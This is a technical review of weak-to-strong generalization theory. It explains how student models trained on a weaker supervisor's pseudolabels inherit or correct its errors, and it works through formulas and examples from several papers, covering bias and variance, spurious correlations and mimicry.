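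In their model, features have high variance in a few directions, one of which determines the correct answer, and low variance in a great many others. The student's features emphasise the important direction more strongly than the supervisor's do. The pseudolabels contain a faint trace of the correct answer, which accumulates as the student sees more of them. The supervisor's mistakes come mainly from directions that the student's features de-emphasise, and their effect on the student grows more slowly. Wu and Sahai call the amount of the true signal left in the student's score the survival, S, and the amount of everything else the contamination, C. The student's accuracy is then

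1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(S/C)

This is about 53% when S/C is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 97% when it is 10.

The number of pseudolabels needed depends on the features. With one choice of parameters from their diagrams, a supervisor trained on n correct labels has to label more than n^1.2 inputs. For n = 10,000 that would be about 63,000 inputs, although the theorem is exact only in the limit of large n. In their simulations, which used n = 50, accuracy rose gradually with the number of pseudolabels instead of jumping between phases.

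This differs from the limiting case, in which a student that has all of its supervisor's features copies it exactly, because that case assumes enough labels to estimate every direction accurately. Wu and Sahai's student has far more features than labels, so it learns the strongly emphasised directions well and most of the others poorly. They expect imitation to return once the labels greatly outnumber the features. They also expect a separate imitation phase if the student's features give intermediate emphasis to the direction behind the supervisor's mistakes. They haven't proved either conjecture, but if they are right, adding pseudolabels could help a student up to a point and then harm it. Their supervisor makes errors largely because its training set is small, and a supervisor that lacks a concept altogether may make a different kind of error.

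Xue and colleagues use benign overfitting to object to the theories based on expansion. They argue that Lang and colleagues, and later Shin and colleagues, attribute correction entirely to underfitting, meaning that the student corrects a mistake only by failing to fit it in training. If so, these theories would not explain how a student can fit every training label and still improve on its supervisor.

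The objection applies more to the usual explanation of expansion than to the theorems. Theorem 4.1 of Lang and colleagues measures disagreement over the population of inputs, so a student can match every label in its training sample and still have the disagreement the theorem requires. Such a student could also satisfy the robustness condition if its memorised corrections don't affect neighbouring inputs. The theorem doesn't explain why a student that fits all of its training labels would disagree with the supervisor on new inputs, but the division into principal and non-principal features does.

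### Ranking supervisors by their features

Theorem 3.8 contains the correct labels, which an experimenter usually doesn't have. Xue and colleagues therefore replace them with the worst case. If C is the average squared label, then, apart from a vanishing error,

prediction gap ≤ C · ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖²

where the norm is the largest factor by which the operator can stretch any pattern of labels. The norm depends only on the two models' features for unlabelled inputs. If it is near 1, there is some pattern that the student can learn almost completely and the supervisor can hardly learn at all.

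They tested this metric in three experiments. In each, they kept the student fixed, trained it on labels from many different supervisors, and compared the metric with the student's test error.

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Part trained | Rank correlation with student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | Final layer | Strong |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text-embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Two language tasks | Final layer | Strong, but lower with some settings |
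| Qwen-7B, a language model | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model | Strong, and about 0.6 with the worst settings |

The third experiment is the most relevant because it follows the procedure of Burns and colleagues, in which training changes the whole model and leaves no features fixed. Xue and colleagues used the pretrained models' internal activations in their place and still found a strong correlation. The last two experiments also measured classification error, although the theorem is about squared error.

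In practice, the metric still relies partly on labels. It requires choosing which directions count as principal and how strong the penalties are. In the third experiment, Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations of these settings for each dataset and reported the best result, which they could identify only by knowing the students' true errors. The worst result, about 0.6, is therefore a better guide to what an experimenter without labels could expect.

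The metric predicted the student's error better than the supervisor's size or number of dimensions did. Among the smaller language models, size had little relation to the student's error. In the molecular experiment, some small supervisors produced better students than larger ones did, probably because the small ones had trained for longer. Comparing the metric with the supervisor's own accuracy would have been a harder test, since more accurate supervisors probably tend to produce better students.

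A worst-case metric can also be misleading for a particular task. If the student represents review length much better than the supervisor does, the metric goes up, but the difference doesn't affect labels that depend only on sentiment.

These experiments all predict the student's total error but don't test which inputs it gets wrong. The theory gives some information about this, since P_s(I − P_w)y has one entry for each training input, and large entries should indicate where the student departs most from the ceiling. But calculating these entries requires the correct labels, and the metric reduces the operator to a single number. Turning directions in a model's features into regions of inputs requires a further step.

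### Accuracy and unlabelled data aren't enough

Li and Cai prove that the simpler method of choosing the most accurate supervisor can fail badly, because a supervisor's accuracy fixes only the sum of the inherited and filtered parts of its error. If the supervisor's mean squared error is 5 and the lowest error the student's features allow is 1, the student's error can be anything from 1 to 6, given enough dimensions inside and outside the space the student can express. Knowing how several supervisors' errors correlate doesn't narrow this range.

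Suppose one supervisor has a mean squared error of 1, all of it expressible by the student, and another has an error of 10, of which only 0.1 is expressible. If the student can express the truth, its error is 1 with the first supervisor and 0.1 with the second, so the less accurate supervisor produces the better student. Li and Cai prove a similar result for weighted combinations of supervisors. The weights that make the combined labels most accurate can leave the student with an excess error arbitrarily many times larger than the weights that are best for the student.

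Unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful, but they can't reveal what the student will inherit either. Li and Cai show why with two indistinguishable worlds that differ only in the correct answers. Each input has three attributes, u, z and v, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can express any combination of u and z but can't represent v. Supervisor 1 gives the label 2u + z + v and Supervisor 2 gives −2u + z − v, so their students learn 2u + z and −2u + z.

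| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training on Supervisor 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Supervisor 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student's error | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain from training on Supervisor 2 | 3 | −1 |

In World A, Supervisor 1 is right about v, but its student loses this information because it can't represent v. In World B, Supervisor 1 has the sign of v wrong, which adds 4 to its mean squared error. Its student ignores v, which adds only 1 to the student's error. The misfit is 1 in both worlds, so we can't tell from it whether the student is better or worse than its supervisor.

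Without correct labels, any rule for deciding whether training on a given supervisor helps must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. The best combination of the supervisors also differs, with Supervisor 1 weighted 5/8 in World A and 3/8 in World B.

In both worlds, a student trained on correct labels would have an error of 1 and beat both supervisors, so neither world is an unusually hard case. The difficulty comes from the part of the truth that the student can't express. If the experimenter knew that the student could express all of the truth, the misfit would give the gain exactly. Even then, the experimenter might not be able to tell from unlabelled data which supervisor produces the better student, because the gain is relative to the supervisor's own error, which is unknown.

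The missing information is small, however. For a projecting or other linear student, Li and Cai write the gain as

gain = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2⟨f, g − s⟩

Unlabelled data determine the first two terms, which are 6 and 5 for Supervisor 1. The only unknown is the average of the correct answer times g − s, the part of the label that the student fails to absorb. Here g − s is v, and the average is 1 in World A and −1 in World B. Within each world, the product has the same sign on every input, so one noise-free correct label would distinguish the two worlds. Real tasks would need more labels, but Li and Cai show that the number needed to choose among supervisors depends on the number of unresolved differences between the candidate students, not on the number of features the student has.

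Knowing how the supervisor trained can also replace some of the correct labels. Xue and colleagues' metric relies on such knowledge, since it assumes that the supervisor fitted correct labels using its own features. If that fit is exact least squares, the supervisor's labels can be used to recover the part of the truth that its features can express, but not the rest. Li and Cai show that unlabelled data then determine the gain only if the student's predictions lie entirely within the part the supervisor can express. If the student extends the labels in directions the supervisor can't represent, correct labels are still needed to tell whether this helped.

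All of these results assume that the student's predictions are a linear function of its training labels and that the experimenter doesn't retune the training procedure for each supervisor. Fine-tuning a whole language model satisfies neither condition exactly, so the positive formulas are at best approximate for a fine-tuned model. But that is no reason to think unlabelled data would reveal more about such a student.

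## Random and systematic supervisor errors

Some of a supervisor's errors come from the particular examples it trained on, and a different sample would have produced different errors. Others would recur with any sample, for instance because the supervisor lacks a feature that the task requires. Statisticians separate the two by taking the supervisor's average prediction over all possible training samples. The mean squared difference between this average and the truth is the squared bias. The mean squared difference between individual supervisors' predictions and the average is the variance. The squared bias and the variance add up to the expected squared error.

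### Averaging over inputs

A student normally learns from a single supervisor, so it can't average several supervisors' predictions. It can still remove much of the variance by averaging over inputs.

Suppose the correct answer is 2a, where a is a normally distributed feature with mean 0 and variance 1. The supervisor uses a and 99 irrelevant features, all independent and with the same distribution. It fits the 100 weights by least squares to 1,101 labels with random noise of variance 1. Each weight then has an expected squared error of 1/(1,101 − 100 − 1) = 0.001, so the supervisor's expected squared error is 0.1.

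A student that has only the feature a receives pseudolabels equal to (2 + e)a plus 99 small terms from the irrelevant features, where e is the supervisor's error in the weight on a. Those terms are unrelated to a, so over many inputs they cancel out when the student estimates its one weight. With unlimited pseudolabels, the student learns (2 + e)a, and its expected error is 0.001, or 1% of the supervisor's. The error e is as random as the supervisor's other errors, but it remains because it changes every pseudolabel in the same way as a true weight of 2 + e would.

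Now suppose the correct answer is 2a + b, and the supervisor has no feature for b. Every such supervisor leaves out b, whichever sample it trains on. The pseudolabels are therefore unrelated to b, and a student with both features gives b a weight of zero. This omission gives the student a squared error of 1, however many pseudolabels it trains on. A student can remove a systematic error only if its own features can't express that error, as in the projection argument, but this student's features can express it.

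### Shared and separate features

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much variance a student inherits from its supervisor when their features partly overlap. Both models fit only linear weights on pretrained features. The supervisor's relevant features span d_w dimensions and the student's span d_s. The overlap, d_o, is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces, so each shared dimension adds 1 and each pair of directions that nearly coincide adds slightly less.

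If the supervisor trains on n labels with noise variance σ², and the student on N pseudolabels, then for normally distributed features

supervisor's variance = σ² · d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student's variance = σ² · [d_o + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_o)] / (n − d_w − 1)

The d_o term is the variance in the shared directions, which the student copies in full no matter how large N is. The other term comes from errors in directions that only the supervisor has. These errors act as independent noise in the student's training labels, and a model with d_s weights fitted to N examples retains only a fraction d_s/N of such noise.

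Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's brand. One model might use the logo, which takes few features, and another the shape of the body, which takes many. A supervisor that misjudges body shapes makes errors almost unrelated to logos, so a student that uses logos can average out those errors.

The table applies the formula with d_s = 100, d_w = 200 and n = 1,201. The supervisor's variance is then 0.2σ².

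| Pseudolabels | Student's variance, overlap 10 | Student's variance, overlap 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.029σ² | 0.101σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.012σ² | 0.091σ² |
| Unlimited | 0.010σ² | 0.090σ² |

If the strong model trained directly on the supervisor's 1,201 labels, its variance would be about 0.091σ². With an overlap of 90, weak supervision therefore offers almost no advantage over direct training. Simulations with the same dimensions show the same pattern. With an overlap of 10, the student beat both the supervisor and the directly trained strong model, provided n was moderate and N large. With an overlap of 90, it beat only the supervisor.

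There is no comparable reduction for bias. Dong and colleagues prove only that the student's bias is at most the supervisor's bias plus the student's approximation error, which is the lowest error its features allow. Their main results assume that both models' approximation errors are small compared with the label noise. When they lowered the noise variance in the simulations from 0.01 to 0.0004, about the size of the approximation errors, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

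This limits what we can conclude from the theory about capable supervisors with large training sets. As the training set grows, the supervisor's variance shrinks but its bias doesn't, so a growing share of its error is bias, which the student tends to keep.

### Correcting a supervisor's regularization

Variance also depends on how strongly training constrains the supervisor. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ, on large weights, which shrinks them towards zero. A larger penalty lowers the variance but adds bias, since the predictions become systematically too small. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses students and supervisors that use the same features but different penalties.

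With d features, n labels, noise variance σ² and a true signal of total variance 1, the best penalty for the supervisor is σ²d/n. For 500 features, 2,000 labels and σ² = 1, that is 0.25. A supervisor with no penalty would have a squared error of about 0.33, all of it variance. A student with unlimited pseudolabels and a penalty of 1/3 shrinks the supervisor's weights by a quarter. This reduces the variance to 0.1875 and adds a squared bias of 0.0625, for a total error of 0.25. The student improves on its supervisor by applying the regularization that the supervisor lacked, and its error is close to the 0.236 of a supervisor with the best penalty.

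If the supervisor's penalty is at or above the best value, the student can never beat the supervisor in this way, because further shrinkage adds more error from bias than it removes from variance. If the supervisor's penalty is too low and there are more pseudolabels than features, any sufficiently small penalty on the student helps. With fewer pseudolabels than features, the student loses some information, so its penalty must lie within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

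In the paper's other ridge result, the student has a better-shaped penalty. Pretraining has taught it a direction that correlates with the true weights, and it penalises weights less along this direction than along others. It can then suppress noise in those other directions without shrinking the signal as much. The benefit grows with the square of the correlation, and if the correlation is high enough, the student can beat even a supervisor whose penalty was ideal or too strong.

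### Random-feature networks

A supervisor can also make random errors even when it has unlimited correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second. The supervisor has few neurons and fits the truth as well as those neurons allow. The student has many more. The variance comes from the supervisor's random draw of neurons, not from its training sample.

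They showed that a much wider student needs to stop training early to improve on its supervisor, and that the student's error can't shrink faster than the square of the supervisor's. Oliveira and Paquette derive formulas that explain both results. Suppose the truth is a single pattern with variance 1, and the supervisor on average leaves a fraction r of it unlearned. The supervisor's expected error is then r, of which r² is bias and r(1 − r) is variance. If r is 0.1, the error is 0.01 bias and 0.09 variance, so a student that removed all the variance would have an error of 0.01, the square of 0.1. If r is 0.9, the bias is 0.81, so the student can reduce the error by at most 10%.

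The variance mostly takes the form of complicated patterns, which the student learns late in training. The best time to stop training is therefore after the student has learned the true pattern but before it learns the complicated ones, since a student trained forever reproduces the supervisor.

Suppose the inputs have 100 dimensions, the supervisor has a million neurons, and the true function is quadratic. Ignoring constant factors, the supervisor's error is about 1/100 and the best student's is about 1/10,000.

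Oliveira and Paquette also give examples in which the improvement is smaller. If the truth contains a second, weaker pattern that is too complicated for the supervisor to represent, the supervisor's total error can still be tiny, but no stopping time improves on it by more than a constant factor. The student has enough neurons to represent the missing pattern but can't learn it from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor can represent both patterns, the student may need to train so long to learn the weaker one that it also copies some of the supervisor's variance on the stronger one. In one such case, the student's error scales as the supervisor's error to the power 5/3 instead of 2. These results for standard ReLU neurons assume that formulas derived for normally distributed features also apply to them, which simulations support.

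### Copied, damped and missing directions

A student that stops training early has learned some directions in its feature space and barely started on others. *What Makes a Strong Model?* uses this to derive a bound for linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using one example or small batch at a time.

The directions are ordered by how much the student's features vary along them, and the student learns high-variance directions sooner. For any δ between 0 and 1/2, the analysis counts a direction as learned if its variance exceeds a threshold proportional to δ log(n)/n, where n is now the number of pseudolabels. The bound on the student's error then has three parts that matter here:

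- In learned directions, the supervisor's estimation error (its deviation from the best predictor its features allow) counts in full.
- In the remaining directions, the bound multiplies that error by 4δ². With δ = 0.05, only 1% of it passes to the student.
- Whatever part of the truth the student can express and the supervisor can't adds an error that no amount of data removes.

The threshold falls as n grows, so longer training moves directions from the damped group to the copied one. The result is an upper bound, so the student may inherit less than the full error in the directions it has learned.

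The last part has an exact form in the limit of unlimited data. If w is the truth, and P_s and P_w now denote exact projections onto what the student and the supervisor can express, the student's mean squared error exceeds the strong ceiling's by

‖P_s(I − P_w)w‖²

This is the same operator as in Xue and colleagues' Theorem 3.8. In the earlier example, w is 2a + b. The student can express b but the supervisor can't, so the excess is 1. The paper's guarantee that students beat their supervisors assumes that both models can express everything relevant, which sets this term to zero. The guarantee therefore covers only the filtering of noise and doesn't apply when the supervisor has a conceptual gap.

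### Birds on the wrong background

A supervisor's errors can also fall systematically on certain kinds of input. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study tasks in which a feature usually accompanies the correct label without determining it. In the Waterbirds dataset, the bird determines the correct label, and the background is the spurious feature. Most training pictures show waterbirds in front of water or landbirds in front of land, and these form the majority group. The minority group, 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, consists of waterbirds in front of land and landbirds in front of water.

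In their theory, a core feature determines the answer in the same way for both groups, and a separate group feature indicates whether the background is typical. The supervisor's representation entangles the two features, so the supervisor can in effect learn a different rule for each kind of background. It would learn both rules correctly with unlimited labels, but it estimates the minority rule badly when it has few minority examples. This error is technically variance, because another training sample would produce different mistakes, but those mistakes would again be larger in the minority group.

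Let ℓ, u and t be the minority shares of the supervisor's labelled data, the student's pseudolabelled data and the test data, respectively. Liu and colleagues derive the two errors below for a student with unlimited pseudolabels whose group features have nothing in common with the supervisor's. The errors are in units of σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, d is the number of dimensions of the core feature and n is the number of the supervisor's labelled examples.

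supervisor's error = p + S(t − ℓ)²

student's error = 1 + S(u − ℓ)²

Here p, which is at least 2, measures the complexity of the supervisor's group features, and S is the squared distance between the two groups relative to the spread within each. The student always outperforms the supervisor when u = ℓ, but may do worse when u and ℓ differ. For example, with ℓ = 0.4, u = 0.1 and a balanced test set, the student does worse whenever S exceeds 12.5(p − 1).

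The supervisor's error on a balanced test set should be the average of its errors on the two groups, but the formula behind this last result gives a lower value. The derivation uses η² where a mixture containing a share η of minority inputs requires η. This in effect shifts every input's background slightly instead of giving some inputs an unusual one. Redoing the calculation with an actual mixture, for a student whose features don't distinguish the groups, gives a student error of at most 1.4 in this example and a supervisor error of at least 2, so the failure disappears.

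Other conclusions survive the correction. The table takes p = 2, S = 10 and a supervisor whose training data contain 10% minority inputs.

| | Published formula | Actual mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, majority group | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Supervisor, minority group | 10.1 | 5.8 |
| Student, 10% minority pseudolabels, either group | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Student, 50% minority pseudolabels, either group | 2.6 | 1.8 |

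Balancing the pseudolabelled data makes this student worse, and on the majority group its errors exceed its supervisor's. Its errors are equally large in both groups because it has no features that distinguish them. A student that represents the groups exactly as the supervisor does would reproduce the supervisor's errors in each group, so its errors would still be larger in the minority group.

### Experiments with four image datasets

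Liu and colleagues tested these predictions with ten pairings of five pretrained vision models, training only a final layer on frozen features. Besides Waterbirds, they used BFFHQ (faces, where age usually predicts gender), BG-COCO (cats indoors and dogs outdoors) and ImageNet-9 (nine kinds of object with typical backgrounds). The original minority share is 5% in Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5% in BFFHQ and zero in ImageNet-9. They measured how much the student's accuracy exceeded its supervisor's on balanced test sets.

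| Pairs in which a larger minority share among the pseudolabelled images | Waterbirds | BFFHQ | BG-COCO | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raised the gain (supervisor trained on balanced data) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| lowered the gain (supervisor trained on imbalanced data) | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Accuracy on the worst group, measured on all the datasets except ImageNet-9, followed the same pattern in 29 of 30 pairs with a balanced supervisor and 22 of 30 with an imbalanced one. When the student's images were as imbalanced as the supervisor's, the average gain was positive on all four datasets.

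The results in the second row are surprising because balanced data usually make a model rely less on spurious features. The supervisor was the same throughout, so a lower gain means more balanced images made the student less accurate.

For example, let b be a score for how much the bird looks like a waterbird and c a score for how watery the background is, both with variance 1. The target is b, but the supervisor's only input is c. The two scores have a correlation of 0.9 in its training data, so it learns to estimate b as 0.9c. On test images where bird and background are unrelated, its mean squared error is 1.81.

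Suppose the student sees only b. If bird and background also have a correlation of 0.9 in its pseudolabelled images, the labels are mostly right and the student learns 0.81b, with an error of about 0.04. If bird and background are unrelated in those images, the labels contain no information about b, and the student's error is 1. A student that sees both b and c learns 0.9c in either case and copies the supervisor's error of 1.81. Unlike the errors in Liu and colleagues' theory, the supervisor's error here is bias. The student that sees only b removes nearly all of it in the correlated case because the background matches the bird in most of its training images.

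The majority rule gives a similar explanation of the experiments. A supervisor trained on imbalanced data probably mislabels many waterbirds on land. A more balanced set contains more of these pictures, so wrong labels can outnumber right ones among similar images.

### Retraining on confident images

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which group an image belongs to. After ordinary training on the pseudolabels, they keep only the images on which the student is most confident, between 20% and 100% of them, and retrain the student on these images with their pseudolabels. They replace the usual cross-entropy loss with

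loss = (1 − s^q) / q

where s is the probability that the student assigns to the pseudolabel. As q approaches zero this becomes cross-entropy, while a larger q reduces the penalty for confidently rejecting a pseudolabel. Under cross-entropy, a pseudolabel to which the student assigns 1% costs 6.6 times as much as one to which it assigns 50%. With q = 0.7 it costs only 2.5 times as much, so a few wrong labels have less influence.

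They tested the method where the mismatch was largest, pairing a balanced supervisor with imbalanced pseudolabelled images, or an imbalanced supervisor with balanced ones. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and setting. The mean relative improvement was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 10% with the balanced supervisor and 32% with the imbalanced one.

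When the supervisor's training images were imbalanced and the student's were balanced, selecting confident images helped more than replacing cross-entropy. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the images instead of the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4. The researchers tuned both the share of images selected and q, and they took any validation images from a group-balanced set.

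In this setting, the high-confidence images came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of them had correct pseudolabels. The wrong labels, and most of the student's own errors, must therefore be among the lower-confidence images, which include almost the whole minority group. The remedy leaves most of these images out of retraining and doesn't correct their labels. If the student improves on waterbirds in front of land, it must have learned what a waterbird looks like from waterbirds in front of water.

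## How large a cluster must be before the student keeps it

A student that can't distinguish the rare pictures of waterbirds in front of land from the common ones of waterbirds in front of water has to give both the same answer, so correct labels on the common pictures can outweigh wrong labels on the rare ones. If it can distinguish them, it may learn the wrong answer for the rare ones. Whether wrong labels form a local majority therefore depends partly on how finely the student divides its inputs. An invented example makes this exact and connects the neighbourhood theories to the geometric ones.

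### Wrong labels on a ring

Suppose 1,000 inputs are evenly spaced around a ring, and the correct label for every one is +1. The supervisor labels 100 of them −1. The student can learn any combination of a constant and waves that complete up to m cycles around the ring:

s(θ) = a₀ + Σ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ), summed over k from 1 to m

where θ is an input's position as an angle. The student fits the labels by least squares and answers with the sign of s. The cutoff m is its resolution, since a wave with more cycles changes over a shorter distance.

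If every tenth label is wrong, the labels average 0.8 and their pattern repeats 100 times around the ring. This pattern contains no waves of 1 to 99 cycles, so for any m below 100 the student learns only the constant 0.8 and corrects all 100 errors.

Now suppose the 100 wrong labels are adjacent and form one arc, with its centre at θ = 0. The fit is then very close to the first terms of the labels' Fourier series:

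s(θ) = 0.8 − (4/π) Σ [sin(0.1πk)/k] cos kθ, summed over k from 1 to m

At the centre of the arc every cosine is 1, and the first three terms of the sum are 0.309, 0.294 and 0.270. With m = 2 the output is 0.8 − 1.273 × 0.603, or about +0.03. Adding the third term lowers it to −0.31.

| Cutoff m | Output at the arc's centre | Student's error rate | Smallest arc the student keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
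| 1 | +0.41 | 0% | 17.2% of the ring |
| 2 | +0.03 | 0% | 10.4% |
| 3 | −0.31 | 11.7% | 7.4% |
| 10 | −1.35 | 9.5% | 2.5% |

The student only just corrects the arc at m = 2 and keeps it at m = 3 and above. At m = 3 it does worse than the supervisor, whose error rate is 10%. Its output can't change sign sharply enough, so it also mislabels some inputs on either side of the arc that the supervisor labelled correctly. At m = 10 it follows the arc's edges more closely and reproduces nearly all of the supervisor's mistakes.

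Squared error gives a different ranking. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.4 whether its mistakes are scattered or adjacent. The student's is 0.04 when the mistakes are scattered. When they form the arc, it is 0.19 for m = 2, 0.25 for m = 3 and 0.36 for m = 10. So by the measure that the projection argument uses, the student with m = 3 improves on its supervisor, even though it gets every input in the arc wrong and some others too.

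The same student also takes a vote. Its output at any input is a weighted average of all the labels, in which a label at distance x has a weight proportional to

1 + 2 Σ cos kx, summed over k from 1 to m

The weight is largest at x = 0 and stays positive up to a distance of 1/(2m + 1) of the ring on each side. This distance is 20% of the ring for m = 2 and just under 5% for m = 10, so m sets the size of the neighbourhood, much as K does for nearest neighbours. Some weights farther away are negative, so the output can fall below −1. The student keeps an arc if it covers about a quarter of the stretch with positive weights.

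### Density depends on resolution

An arc of errors that covers 3% of the ring is too small for the student with m = 3 to keep, but the student with m = 10 keeps it. The supervisor's errors are the same in both cases, so whether they count as "locally dense" depends on what the student can resolve. A student with finer resolution can keep smaller clusters. At m = 300, the student on the ring even reproduces the evenly spread errors, outputting −0.4 at each mislabelled input.

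Resolution can depend on the length of training as well as the size of the network, as it does in the random-feature networks of Oliveira and Paquette. By time t the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of each pattern in the supervisor's labels, where ψ is much smaller for complicated patterns. With 100-dimensional inputs, a pattern of degree four takes roughly 10,000 times as long to learn as one of degree two, ignoring constant factors. Stopping early therefore acts like a low cutoff on the ring, and training longer raises the cutoff.

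The ring fixes which inputs are close together, so it leaves out an important advantage of strong students. Better pretraining can change which inputs are neighbours, just as organising reviews by meaning instead of vocabulary gave the scathing review different neighbours. If an annotator labelled poodles as cats, the poodles would be grouped together in a representation dominated by curly fur, but spread among correctly labelled dogs in one dominated by species. A more capable model probably represents both species and breed better, so greater capability could make this error easier to correct or easier to keep.

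### What the student brings from pretraining

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a case in which pretraining determines whether the student can learn at all. The correct answer depends on a single unknown direction in d-dimensional space, through a curve with no overall linear or quadratic trend. The supervisor uses the same curve with a somewhat wrong direction. If the number of labels is only proportional to d, a student that starts from a random direction fails even when the labels are correct, because it can learn almost nothing from them about which way to move.

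They represent pretraining by the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If this direction is close enough to the true one, the student starts in a region where training pulls it towards the truth. Its expected squared distance from the true direction after T steps is then at most, apart from a vanishing term,

(1 − r)^T · D₀ + [1 − (1 − r)^T] · D∞

where r is a small positive rate, D₀ is the squared radius of the region and D∞ is a floor. The floor has one part that shrinks with the step size and another, 2φ²/μ², that doesn't. Here φ limits how far the supervisor's labels can distort the training gradient, and μ measures the strength of the pull towards the truth. Pretraining provides the good start, but the supervisor's bias still limits the guarantee.

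The theorem can show that the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor only when the supervisor is outside the region. The inequality that gives the floor also implies that a supervisor inside the region has a squared distance from the truth of at most φ²/μ², which is already below the floor. In the simulations, students with a good start quickly beat their supervisor, but long training slowly moved them back towards its level.

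Yao and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two open language models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint they froze the model's features and trained a linear classifier on them as the student, using preference labels from a one-billion-parameter supervisor of the same model family. With Pythia, the students failed to beat the supervisor for roughly the first 15 checkpoints, then improved and levelled off. Their accuracy closely tracked how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from the checkpoint, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on a harmlessness dataset. A strong correlation is expected, because the students were also linear classifiers on those features. The experiment supports the claim that pretraining supplies useful features, but it measured total accuracy, not which of the supervisor's errors the students kept.

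In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), pretraining gives the student less specific knowledge. The models have to learn a reward that is a sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction. The student starts with a low-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction for each task, but it still has to find the target task's direction within that subspace, using labels from a weak model that specialises in that task. The number of labels needed grows as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the subspace, and depends on the much larger input dimension only through logarithmic factors.

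In the simulation, with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, suitable target-task neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for a second task kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels pulled many of these second-task neurons towards the target task. But the two procedures also used different inputs and transformed the labels differently, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels protect existing knowledge better than correct ones.

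The theorem guarantees that the student finds the target direction, but only to an accuracy limited by the supervisor's own error. The student may therefore be no more accurate than its supervisor at finding that direction. It surpasses the supervisor by keeping features for other tasks.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a related analysis by Moniri and Hassani, is the source of the earlier result about a student that combines a hard skill from pretraining with an easy one from its supervisor's labels. Their example is a conversation in an unfamiliar language, where vocabulary and grammar are the easy skills and logical reasoning is the hard one. Each skill corresponds to a direction in the space of inputs. One training step on the supervisor's labels aligns the student's network with the easy direction without erasing the hard one.

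Moniri and Hassani's theorem covers only the network's first layer, which computes features, after a single step. It doesn't show that the student's answers still use the hard feature, so it doesn't contradict the earlier example, in which the student gave feature b a weight of zero because its supervisor had left b out. Awano and Suzuki point out that fitting the output layer to a specialised supervisor would drive the weights on other tasks' features to zero, because the labels contain no signal for those tasks. They suggest penalising changes from the pretrained output weights. Without a restraint of this kind, a student could keep the knowledge needed to correct its supervisor but stop using it.

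### Mimicry in the limit

A strong enough student can learn the supervisor's own function, mistakes included. That function fits every pseudolabel, whereas the true function differs from the pseudolabels wherever the supervisor is wrong. Given enough pseudolabels, the student should therefore learn to mimic its supervisor.

We can estimate how many labels it takes for an idealised Bayesian student to keep the supervisor's errors. The student compares a random-mistakes hypothesis, in which the labels are true except for random mistakes 10% of the time, with a mimicry hypothesis, in which they follow the supervisor's rule exactly. The random-mistakes hypothesis requires about 0.47 bits per label to specify which labels are wrong. The mimicry hypothesis requires none, but it takes more bits to state. If the supervisor's rule takes 1,000 extra bits, mimicry becomes the better explanation after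 about 2,100 labels. If the exception is as simple as "poodles are cats" and takes 20 bits, about 40 labels are enough. If the mistakes have no pattern that the student can represent, it has to list them individually, which takes as many bits as mimicry saves, so mimicry never becomes the better explanation.

This fits the ring example, where a coarse student can describe errors in one arc but not errors spread evenly around the ring. It also shows that the argument makes an assumption about whether a larger model contains the smaller model's function. The larger model may not, because there may be no combination of its features that reproduces the smaller model's particular mistakes.

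There is some evidence for mimicry in language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports experiments in which students learned from between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (units of text) produced by smaller teachers. Students achieved a lower loss than their teachers only when the amount of text was limited. With enough text, their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. The paper suggests that the larger student can represent the teacher's function and eventually sees enough of its outputs to copy it. It adds that this explains the results only at the smallest and largest amounts of text, not why students do better in between.

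*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves a similar result for linear models trained without early stopping or a penalty on large weights. When the student and supervisor share p features, the student copies the supervisor exactly once it has at least p pseudolabels. With fewer, it keeps only the part of the supervisor's function that those labels determine, and this loss can remove more error than signal. In one simulation with 400 features, the student started to beat its supervisor at about 17 labels, and its advantage shrank towards zero as the number of labels approached 400.

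Early stopping can prevent mimicry even with unlimited labels. Oliveira and Paquette's infinitely wide student can represent its supervisor exactly, but it still outperforms it if training ends at the right time.

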